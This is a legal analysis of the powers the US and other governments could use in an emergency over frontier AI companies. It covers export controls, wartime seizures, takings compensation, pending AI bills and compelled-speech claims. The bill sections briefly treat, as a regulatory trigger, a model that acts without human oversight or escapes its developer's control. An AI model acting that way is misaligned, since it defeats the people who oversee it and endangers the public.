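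The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include writing sent by cable and the facilities and services "incidental" to sending it. A running AI model receives writing by cable and sends writing back. Gigafact notes that some people read the section as an internet "kill switch" and that Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group have tried to amend it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the president's powers under the section "sweeping and perhaps troubling".

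The company would argue that Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind, because the same provision lets the president suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission, which does not regulate data centres as such. This is a good argument against taking over a whole data centre but a weaker one against cutting its outside connections. The provision is harder to apply to training, because training a model does not involve communicating with anyone. But if a training run were spread over several linked sites, closing the links would interrupt it.

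The section would help a president most if a foreign military had hijacked a data centre to attack the power grid. After proclaiming a threat of war, the president could cite the section as authority to close the connection, and would have much less need to rely on inherent power.

### Export controls

The government has forced an American company to withdraw a leading AI model only once, through a Commerce Department order in June 2026. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*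 (2026) describes extending export controls to models, and to mere access to them, as unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, without explaining how it applied to all other foreigners. The letter also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology.

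A harder question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department's 2016 rule did not count merely potential access as a release. The department had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls.

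Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the export rules don't treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. On the published arguments, Commerce would probably have had trouble defending the part of the order that covered users inside the country.

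The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any such ruling. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

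A company that trains a model in Texas and gives no foreigner access to the weights exports nothing, so Commerce could not stop the training the same way. But the June letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and giving a foreign engineer the weights is much more clearly a release than answering a customer's question. An order limited to foreign employees could therefore take many researchers off a project overnight without forbidding the project.

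In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because it attaches conditions to hardware that the department already controls. It does not restrict an American company training its own model in the United States.

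### Sanctions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad may block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreigner has "any interest". This can include property owned by American organisations. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, and a federal appeals court accepted that foreigners could have an interest in money the charity legally owned.

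The government might argue that an AI company's foreign investors give it the same legal basis to act. That would be a large step, because the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad, while a shareholder does not own a company's servers. If one foreign shareholder were enough, a president could shut down almost any listed company in the country. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, judges would be unlikely to accept the argument without much clearer wording in the law.

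The law would work better for cutting off foreign customers, as Treasury has done with some cloud services for Russia. Even there, it exempts "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, a model and its answers arguably qualify. The law lets the president confiscate property outright only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in or helped the attack.

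### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency finds that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last a year, officials can renew them, and several thousand are in force.

Such an order could stop a company from publishing a new training method but not from using it. AI companies can also avoid the law by not applying for a patent, and they usually keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets anyway.

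Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone files an application, and even if a private person works it out without government help. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the principle.

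An AI model could produce restricted data that its developer never put into it. If a model could reliably explain how to build a nuclear bomb, the government might ask a judge to forbid its release, or claim that the weights themselves contained the secret. The second claim would be new, and would give the government some control over the weights of any sufficiently capable model. But the developer could answer it by making the model forget the subject or refuse to discuss it, and the Atomic Energy Act would give officials no grounds to stop a model that was dangerous in some other way. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret from the moment it is created.

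### The 1942 shutdowns

During the Second World War the government stopped civilian car production, and gold mining the War Production Board considered nonessential, without seizing the companies. In January 1942 the board ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars, and the last ones left the assembly lines in February. The factories switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. That October the board issued Order L-208, which gave the gold mines 60 days to shut down. The board wanted their equipment and miners for copper and other war metals, though it could not force the miners to take those jobs. The order stayed in force until the summer of 1945, and the Supreme Court later held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

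These orders are a closer precedent for halting AI training than any of the wartime seizures. The gold order rested on the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the president allocate scarce materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. The DPA's allocation power uses almost exactly the same words. In October 1950 officials used it to forbid the construction of bowling alleys, racetracks and other places of amusement, to save building materials. The Commerce Department's current regulations, in 15 C.F.R. part 700, also allow directives that require a company to stop production or forbid it to use particular materials or facilities.

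Suppose a war cuts off chip supplies from Taiwan and the Pentagon needs far more computing than it can rent. Commerce orders the owners of large clusters to suspend all training runs above a certain size and sell the time to military users. This order would resemble the one to the carmakers. If it controlled the civilian market generally, the president would need to make the DPA's findings on scarcity, but these would be easy to support in those conditions.

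The same order would be much harder to defend if officials only wanted to stop a dangerous training run, because the chips would stand idle instead of going to someone else. The government could cite the words "upon such conditions" and the protection of critical infrastructure, which the DPA counts as national defence. But the board closed the gold mines to free workers and machinery for the war, and Commerce's regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt normal supply. A court would probably see the order as safety regulation that Congress had not authorised.

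Electricity raises the same problem. During a real shortage, the Energy Department could order a utility to supply an arms factory before a data centre. The DPA's special energy power is less useful here because it exists to maximise supply. Other powers cover particular energy sources. For example, under the U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015), the government may take possession of a licensed hydroelectric project when the president finds that national safety demands it. These powers would let officials put pressure on a data centre, but a company with electricity from elsewhere could carry on training.

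### Shares and vetoes

When the government cannot order a company to do something, it may be able to bargain for it. In June 2025 the Trump administration approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in return for a "golden share", one that carries vetoes but little or no ordinary ownership. It lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. Two months later Intel sold the government about a tenth of its shares for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants Intel had already won under a 2022 chip manufacturing law.

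The legal basis for the Pentagon's stakes is more disputed. The Pentagon spent $400 million on preferred stock in MP Materials under Title III of the DPA. Defenders can argue that Title III allows the president to "make provision" for developing production capabilities and does not specify how, and that the company agreed to the deal and got the money it needed.

Critics can reply that Title III does not authorize equity stakes, because it lists purchases of goods, loans and guarantees, and Congress mentions equity explicitly when it means to allow it, as it did in the 2018 law that created a federal agency for investment in developing countries. A 1945 law also bars agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" without specific authority, although it may not cover a minority stake.

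The critics have the better reading of the text, but they may never find anyone able to bring the case to court. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it demanded almost 80 per cent of the company. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no power to take the shares. Two years later an appeals court threw out the shareholders' claims because the right to sue belonged to AIG, which had decided not to. A company that has just accepted a government investment has little reason to challenge it.

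A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over releasing a model, moving the weights abroad or starting a very large training run. No statute in this field clearly gives a president all of these powers. The veto would not require an emergency or lapse when one ended. It would require the company's consent, which officials might obtain in exchange for a contract, an export licence or approval of a merger. By contrast, Senator Sanders's proposal that a public fund own half of each big AI company could not be carried out by agreement if the companies refused. It would require an act of Congress and raise the question of compensation.

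### Bills that would create an emergency power

The main bill on the subject is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would give the government the explicit power over training that existing law lacks. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

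The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. Suppose a company receives one on 1 March. It has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million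 a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

Before a final order, the company could bring only a constitutional claim in court. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The June block on Fable lasted 18 days, so under this procedure it could have ended before any judge considered whether it was reasonable.

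In exchange, the bill would limit the president by making Section 8 the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls or sanctions for that purpose, though they might get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The limit would not affect a demand like the Pentagon's in February, which was about supply.

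The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and regulators could raise that threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If that is right, the Secretary could not use section 8 to stop those models, even if they proved dangerous.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft uses similar figures for deaths and damage but limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

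To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court with a detailed case, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Safety advocates criticised the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that it does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Bullock objected that evaluators would not need a licence and could compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony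 Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The argument for Anthropic's approach is that the executive may abuse an emergency power. In 2026 a federal judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and the Commerce Department withdrew the company's best models by private letter. A judge who rules before an order takes effect protects a company much better than one who reviews it months later. Critics answer that a model can do irreversible harm while lawyers prepare a petition. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so requiring a court's approval need not be slow. But the draft would make a quick ruling difficult by requiring such a detailed case and giving the government's technical judgement no extra weight.

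The same disagreement has held up the Senate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* cites a Punchbowl report that the three senators paused their agreement after Anthropic objected to, among other things, giving Commerce a continuing injunction power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would go further than any of these by requiring developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

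## What would the government owe, and what rights could the company assert?

If a statute allows the government to take over an AI company, the owners lose the argument that the steel companies won in 1952, but they can still demand payment, which taxpayers would fund. The Fifth Amendment ends "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", and lawyers call this kind of acquisition a taking.

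### How a company claims payment

Sometimes the government starts the case itself, as it often did during the Second World War by asking a federal court to condemn a building for temporary use. The court gave the government possession at once and set the price later. If officials take property without going to court, the owner has to sue. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, a claim above $10,000 goes to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides it without a jury. The owner has six years to file and must prove that it had a property interest, that the government took it, and what it was worth.

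In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court read "property" to mean both a thing and the owner's rights to possess, use and dispose of it. It read "taken" to include destroying those rights, even if the government gains nothing.

The government normally owes market value, with nothing added for the owner's special attachment to the property or the government's special need for it. Justice Felix Frankfurter, quoting Oliver Wendell Holmes, wrote in 1949 that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". An AI model might be worth far more to a country at war than to shareholders, but the government would not have to pay the difference.

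### A warehouse and a laundry

In June 1942 the War Department took about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse for a year. General Motors stored car parts there under a 20-year lease, and it cleared the space within eleven days. A jury awarded it $38,597.86, roughly the ordinary rent for an empty building. The company offered to prove that moving out had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

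The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the government owed what a sitting tenant would charge someone who wanted the space for a short time, a price that would reflect the cost of moving out. The government had to pay separately for the ruined fixtures, but not for lost goodwill or other harm to General Motors' business.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so it could end up in a similar position. If the government took the capacity it rents from SpaceX for six months, Anthropic might still owe $1.25 billion a month for machines it couldn't use, unless its contract excused it. But General Motors had a lease, which is property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had only a contract to buy steel plate when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and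 owed the buyer nothing. An AI company that buys computing as a service looks more like Omnia than General Motors.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) was more favorable to owners. The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees and one of the owners, who were brothers, as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its own customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear.

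The family also wanted payment for its "trade routes", the lists of customers built up over many years. The Court agreed, five to four, that these could be property. When the government buys a shop outright, the owner can usually reopen elsewhere and keep the customers. The Kimballs could not, because the Army might return their plant in any year and they would then have had two laundries. Frankfurter told the trial court to work out what a buyer would have paid for control of the customer lists while the Army held the plant, and warned that the family would need solid evidence.

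Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent that the Army had never used the lists. Frankfurter answered that the owner's loss determines compensation. The same reasoning would help an AI company whose customers moved to rivals while the Pentagon used all the company's computers.

### Losses, destruction and closure

The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine from 1 May to 12 October 1943, while the company ran it at a loss. Mine officials had to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property". The company sued for its loss of $36,128.96. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, mainly for higher payments to miners that the War Labor Board had recommended.

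In 1951 all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's seizure of Pewee Coal's mine was a taking, but they split on what the government owed. Hugo Black and three others thought that a government which runs a business keeps the profits and bears the losses, like any other owner. Four dissenters would have paid nothing, because Pewee had not shown that the seizure left it worse off. Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote to uphold Pewee's award, but he thought the government owed only the extra losses it had caused.

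The difference could be large for an AI company that spends more than it earns. Suppose it would have lost $1 billion a month under its own managers but loses $1.5 billion a month under government control. After six months, the government would owe $9 billion under Black's view and $3 billion under Reed's. Reed's view is the safer guide because Black had no majority without Reed's vote.

Owners may get nothing when the government destroys property to keep it from an enemy. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to pay for oil terminals that the Army had destroyed in Manila. The Army told the oil companies on 25 December 1941 that it was requisitioning the terminals, and its engineers blew them up on 31 December as Japanese troops entered the city. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had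 used or destroyed. The Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them rather than keeping them for later use. Justices Douglas and Black dissented, arguing that when one owner's property is essential to the war effort, "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss".

If foreign hackers were about to copy a model and officials wiped the drives first, the government would cite *Caltex*. It would have a weaker case if it deleted a model in peacetime because officials thought the model too dangerous. It could cite an old rule, mentioned in *Caltex*, that a city may pull down houses to stop a fire. But everyone can see a fire, while the company would probably dispute that its model was dangerous.

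*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is the main obstacle to a claim for compensation over an order to stop training. The Court of Claims had found that six mine owners deserved compensation for the wartime closure of their gold mines, and the government put its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that officials had never occupied the mines or used the equipment, the owners had kept all their property, and the order was a reasonable way to save machinery and skilled labour for copper mining. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought it was too formal to make payment depend on whether the government had raised a flag over the mine.

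An AI company under a similar order would also keep its chips, staff and models. It would rely on later cases in which the Court weighed the economic impact of a regulation, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor. A complete halt might wipe out a company whose models quickly go out of date. The government would answer that the Court approved the same kind of temporary wartime restriction in 1958.

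### Does copying the weights take anything?

If the Pentagon copied Claude's weights and left the originals in place, the government would say it had taken nothing, since Anthropic could still run and sell the model.

The company's best precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of a company's data and use the data to assess rivals' products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. A trade secret's value comes from excluding others, so its owner can lose that value while still having the information. The Court called the data's continued usefulness to Monsanto "irrelevant" to the economic harm.

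This reasoning applies well to weights that the company keeps secret, but not to weights it has published for anyone to download, because there is then no secret to take.

The government would reply that Monsanto was harmed because its competitors were helped, and that Anthropic would keep its advantage over OpenAI and Google if the Pentagon kept its copy of the weights secret and used it only for its own work. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic would still lose the power to refuse a customer or charge for a licence. Giving the weights to a rival would very probably be a taking. Secret use by the Pentagon might well be one too, but the company might receive only the price of a licence. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon gives a rough idea of that price.

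Monsanto also lost part of its case, which could matter to AI companies. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets, so using data submitted then could be a taking. After that, Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them by submitting data in return for permission to sell. Congress might therefore be able to require developers to deposit a copy of each new model with the government before selling it.

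Such a law would face an obstacle in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered a scheme to support raisin prices. Growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one year and 30 per cent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects goods as fully as land. According to Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015), the Court also held that selling produce is not a "benefit" the government may withhold until growers give up their rights.

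Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that pesticides are dangerous and raisins are a healthy snack. The government would argue that frontier models are dangerous, as pesticides are. That argument would be good if the model could help make weapons, but poor if the government wanted the deposit in order to use the model for free.

The AI company xAI has already made a takings claim against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. The ruling offers little guidance on model weights, which reveal much more than a summary of training data.

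### Six months' use or outright ownership

Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (February 2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion. Ignoring any debts, the government would owe the owners that amount if it bought the company outright. All the figures below would change in proportion to the valuation.

For six months' use, the government would owe a rent. Assume that investors in such a business expect a return of 12 per cent a year, that the government keeps any profit from running it, and that the company comes back worth as much as before:

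$380 billion × 12% × ½ year = $22.8 billion

If investors expected 20 per cent, the rent would be $38 billion. Either way, it is a small fraction of the purchase price.

The third assumption is the doubtful one, because researchers might resign, customers might leave, and rivals might release better models. If the company is worth 40 per cent less when the government returns it, the owners will have lost another $152 billion.

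| What happens | What the government pays |
| --- | --- |
| It buys the company | $380 billion |
| It uses the company for six months and returns it undamaged | $22.8 billion |
| The value falls by 40 per cent, and the court awards only rent | $22.8 billion |
| The value falls by 40 per cent, and the court also awards the whole fall | $174.8 billion |

A court following the wartime cases would probably award something much closer to the rent alone. In *Kimball Laundry* the Court refused to measure a temporary taking by the change in the property's value, partly because an owner whose property had held its value would then get nothing. It also limited payment for lost customers to the time the Army occupied the laundry. The company would argue that outdated models and an empty research department are damage beyond ordinary wear and tear, like the laundry's worn-out machines. The government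 would call them harm to the business, which the Court excluded from compensation in *General Motors*.

This gives officials a financial reason to seize a company temporarily even if the seizure does lasting harm. In 1945, the Court warned of a similar danger if the government could pay a low rent when it "chops" an owner's interest "into bits" and leaves the rest useless. That passage is probably the company's best argument for getting more than rent.

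### Payment or an injunction

A company that wants to keep its property has to show that the government had no authority to take it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said a district court was wrong to block the EPA from using the data, because an owner can't get an injunction against a taking that is "duly authorized by law" if it can sue for payment later. Congress has set a similar rule for patents and copyrights, whose owners can claim money for federal use but can't stop it.

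The Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays, so a judge has no grounds to forbid a lawful taking that is followed by payment. But paying doesn't make a seizure lawful if Congress never authorised it. In a footnote to *Central Eureka*, the Court wrote that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, and it cited the steel case. Judge Pine had given a practical reason for an injunction in 1952, that owners might recover nothing for an unauthorised seizure.

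The company therefore has to argue in one court that officials had no authority if it wants an injunction, and normally has to accept in another that they did if it wants payment for a taking. Another statute stops the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the company already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. A company worried about its weights would usually ask for the injunction first and claim money only if it lost.

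The Hornes refused to hand over the raisins, used the Fifth Amendment as a defence when the government fined them, and won. An AI company that refused an order under the Defense Production Act would risk criminal charges if its defence failed.

### Retraining as compelled speech

Compensation wouldn't resolve a company's objection that the government was forcing it to express something it rejects. Rozenshtein suggests Anthropic could make this objection to an order to retrain Claude. If decisions about training are editorial choices, the First Amendment might protect them.

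The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court recognised that a company can express itself by choosing what to show, even when algorithms apply its choices. Several justices questioned how far this principle extends. Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a company left the decisions to an AI tool, because the link to any human's opinion might then be too weak.

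Anthropic could reply that its staff write down the values they want Claude to have and train the model to follow them. It could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. An order to retrain Claude would likewise demand new, custom work.

There is less agreement on whether a model's answers are the company's speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers at AI safety organisations, argues that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, but as the users' speech. On that view, what Claude writes for an Army officer is the officer's speech or the government's, and Anthropic has no claim to it.

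Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish encryption software. The judges were willing to protect source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other, but the appeals court did not extend this to the version that only instructs a machine. The case does not bind other courts. Weights look more like machine instructions, since nobody can find an opinion by reading billions of numbers. But people do read a model's answers, so the company could argue that courts should compare the weights to the text the model produces.

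The government's strongest precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools objected to hosting military recruiters because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Court unanimously ruled against them, reasoning that they remained free to criticise the policy and that hosting recruiters did not suggest they agreed with them. Anthropic could likewise keep criticising the Pentagon, and only officials would see the retrained model. The government could also argue that it was regulating what a product does.

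That last argument is most persuasive for the two uses in dispute, because steering a weapon or sorting surveillance records involves little communication with anyone. Anthropic's claim would be even weaker if the Pentagon only cancelled the usage policy and left the model alone, because nobody at Anthropic would have to create anything. Anthropic would have a better case against an order that changed how Claude answers questions about politics or ethics.

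The First Amendment would be a bigger problem for the government if it tried to keep AI research secret. Mark and Scher describe this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". Usually this means that officials must give a company notice and a chance to answer before they act. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Anthropic won on this point when it challenged the supply-chain designation before Judge Lin, who had already blocked the Pentagon's measures while the case was pending.

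The government can answer that in an emergency it may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, and that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment in advance. The Army took possession of the Kimball laundry one day after filing its case, and the jury did not set the price until 1946.

Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. A later hearing may be enough for a data centre, because officials can give the building back, but it would protect the company much less if the government had already copied its model weights. The company would have a strong argument for at least a short hearing first, unless officials could show that a few days' delay would be dangerous. Even then, due process would let the company object to the seizure but would not give it a veto.

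### Could the government make researchers work?

The Thirteenth Amendment bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. It protects Anthropic's researchers, but the company can't use it to resist a seizure. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that in practice punished labourers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. An order that made it a crime for the researchers to resign would face the same objection.

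The government could answer that the Supreme Court has never applied the Thirteenth Amendment to ordinary duties to the state. In 1916 the Court allowed Florida to make men work on the roads several days a year, and in 1918 it upheld the military draft. Congress could in theory draft engineers and assign them to a laboratory. But the power to draft anyone lapsed in 1973, and only men aged 18 to 25 now register, so Congress would have to pass a new law that covered women and older researchers.

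Congress has been reluctant to use the draft in this way. In May 1946 Truman asked for power to draft strikers in industries the government had seized. The House passed his bill the same day by a huge majority, but the Senate refused to grant the power.

Even a lawful draft would only make researchers show up, and would not ensure that they worked well. The Kimball laundry kept running because its staff stayed and the work was routine. Work at a frontier AI company is much less routine, as jhallard argues. Officials could offer high pay, or appeal to patriotism as the government did with the coal miners in 1943. Closing one company to push its staff towards another would be less reliable. After the gold mines closed in 1942, the number of miners who moved to copper and similar metals was, in the Supreme Court's words, "disappointingly small".

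## What powers do other countries have over companies in an emergency?

Several European governments have taken control of companies in the past few years, mostly Russian- or Chinese-owned ones. Germany put a Russian oil group's refining business under a trustee in 2022. The Netherlands restricted a Chinese-owned chipmaker in 2025, and Britain took control of a steelmaker that year and nationalised it in 2026. Chinese officials have wider emergency powers than any of these governments but seldom need them to direct a company.

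| Power | Who decides | Who can review the decision | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers, then both houses of Parliament | Courts | Government, if the regulations provide for compensation |
| UK, steel acts of 2025 and 2026 | Business secretary | Courts, but they can't strike down the acts | Government funds the works; a valuer decides what the old owner gets |
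| Netherlands, Goods Availability Act 1952 | A minister, with the economy minister's agreement | Courts, after an objection | Company, unless its loss is disproportionate |
| Germany, Energy Security Act | Economy ministry | Federal Administrative Court | Company pays for the trusteeship; the state pays for an expropriation |
| EU, Chips Act 2023 | Member states declare a crisis; the European Commission issues orders | EU courts | The buyer, at a fair price |
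| China, defence mobilisation law of 2010 | Standing Committee of the national legislature; local governments requisition | No independent court | Government, under its own rules |

### The British Crown's own power

British ministers have something like a president's inherent power in the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an act of Parliament. The leading case on its limits began in May 1916, when the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The owners left under protest and claimed compensation. The government argued that in wartime the Crown could take property for the defence of the country, and that any payment was a favour.

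The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the hotel's owners in 1920. The Defence Act of 1842 already let the army take buildings and made it pay for them. The judges held that once Parliament has regulated a power by statute, ministers must use the statute and keep to its conditions. This puts them in much the same position as a president in Jackson's weakest category, although the owners sought money, not an order to return the building.

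In 1942 British troops destroyed Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the Japanese army. No statute covered this, so the Crown was using the royal prerogative. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held by three to two that the destruction was lawful but that the Crown had to pay for it. The US Supreme Court had rejected a very similar claim in *Caltex*.

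Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for property the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war. The act applied to past events, so Burmah Oil lost the claim it had just won. Congress could not cancel a Fifth Amendment right to compensation by statute. If British forces wiped an AI company's servers in a war to keep a model from an enemy, the company would probably get no compensation. The 1965 act does not cover property the government takes and uses, so it would not bar a claim for a requisitioned data centre.

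### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general emergency law. It covers war, terrorism and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, including disruption of energy supplies or communications. The king makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if there is no time. These regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do, and the 2004 act expressly allows them to provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation".

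Ministers can make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate or too slow, and each measure is proportionate. The regulations lapse unless both houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't ban strikes or conscript people into the armed forces, and courts can overturn them, including for breaches of human rights.

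The government did not use these powers even during Covid-19, when it relied on public health law and a new act. Ministers could use them on an AI developer in Britain if, say, someone were using its model to attack the power grid. They could not easily use them to get a better model for the army, because wanting one would not be an emergency.

### British Steel

Jingye, a Chinese group, bought British Steel in 2020. In 2025 it considered closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that make steel from raw materials. The government recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April. A bill passed both houses and became law that day (American Legal Blogger, *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions*, 2025).

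UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) lets the business secretary take control in stages:

1. If a steel company in England has stopped using certain assets, or might stop, the minister may issue a notice that their continued use is in the public interest.
2. The company and its directors must then obey the minister's directions. These can require them to sign contracts, hire staff, appoint officers, pay suppliers or refrain from insolvency proceedings.
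3. If they disobey, or there is a risk that they will, the minister may do anything with the assets that the company could do. Officials can enter the site by force.
4. The government can recover the cost of taking control from the company or its group. It may pay compensation but does not have to.

Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Jingye kept its shares under the act, so this was a seizure but not yet a nationalisation.

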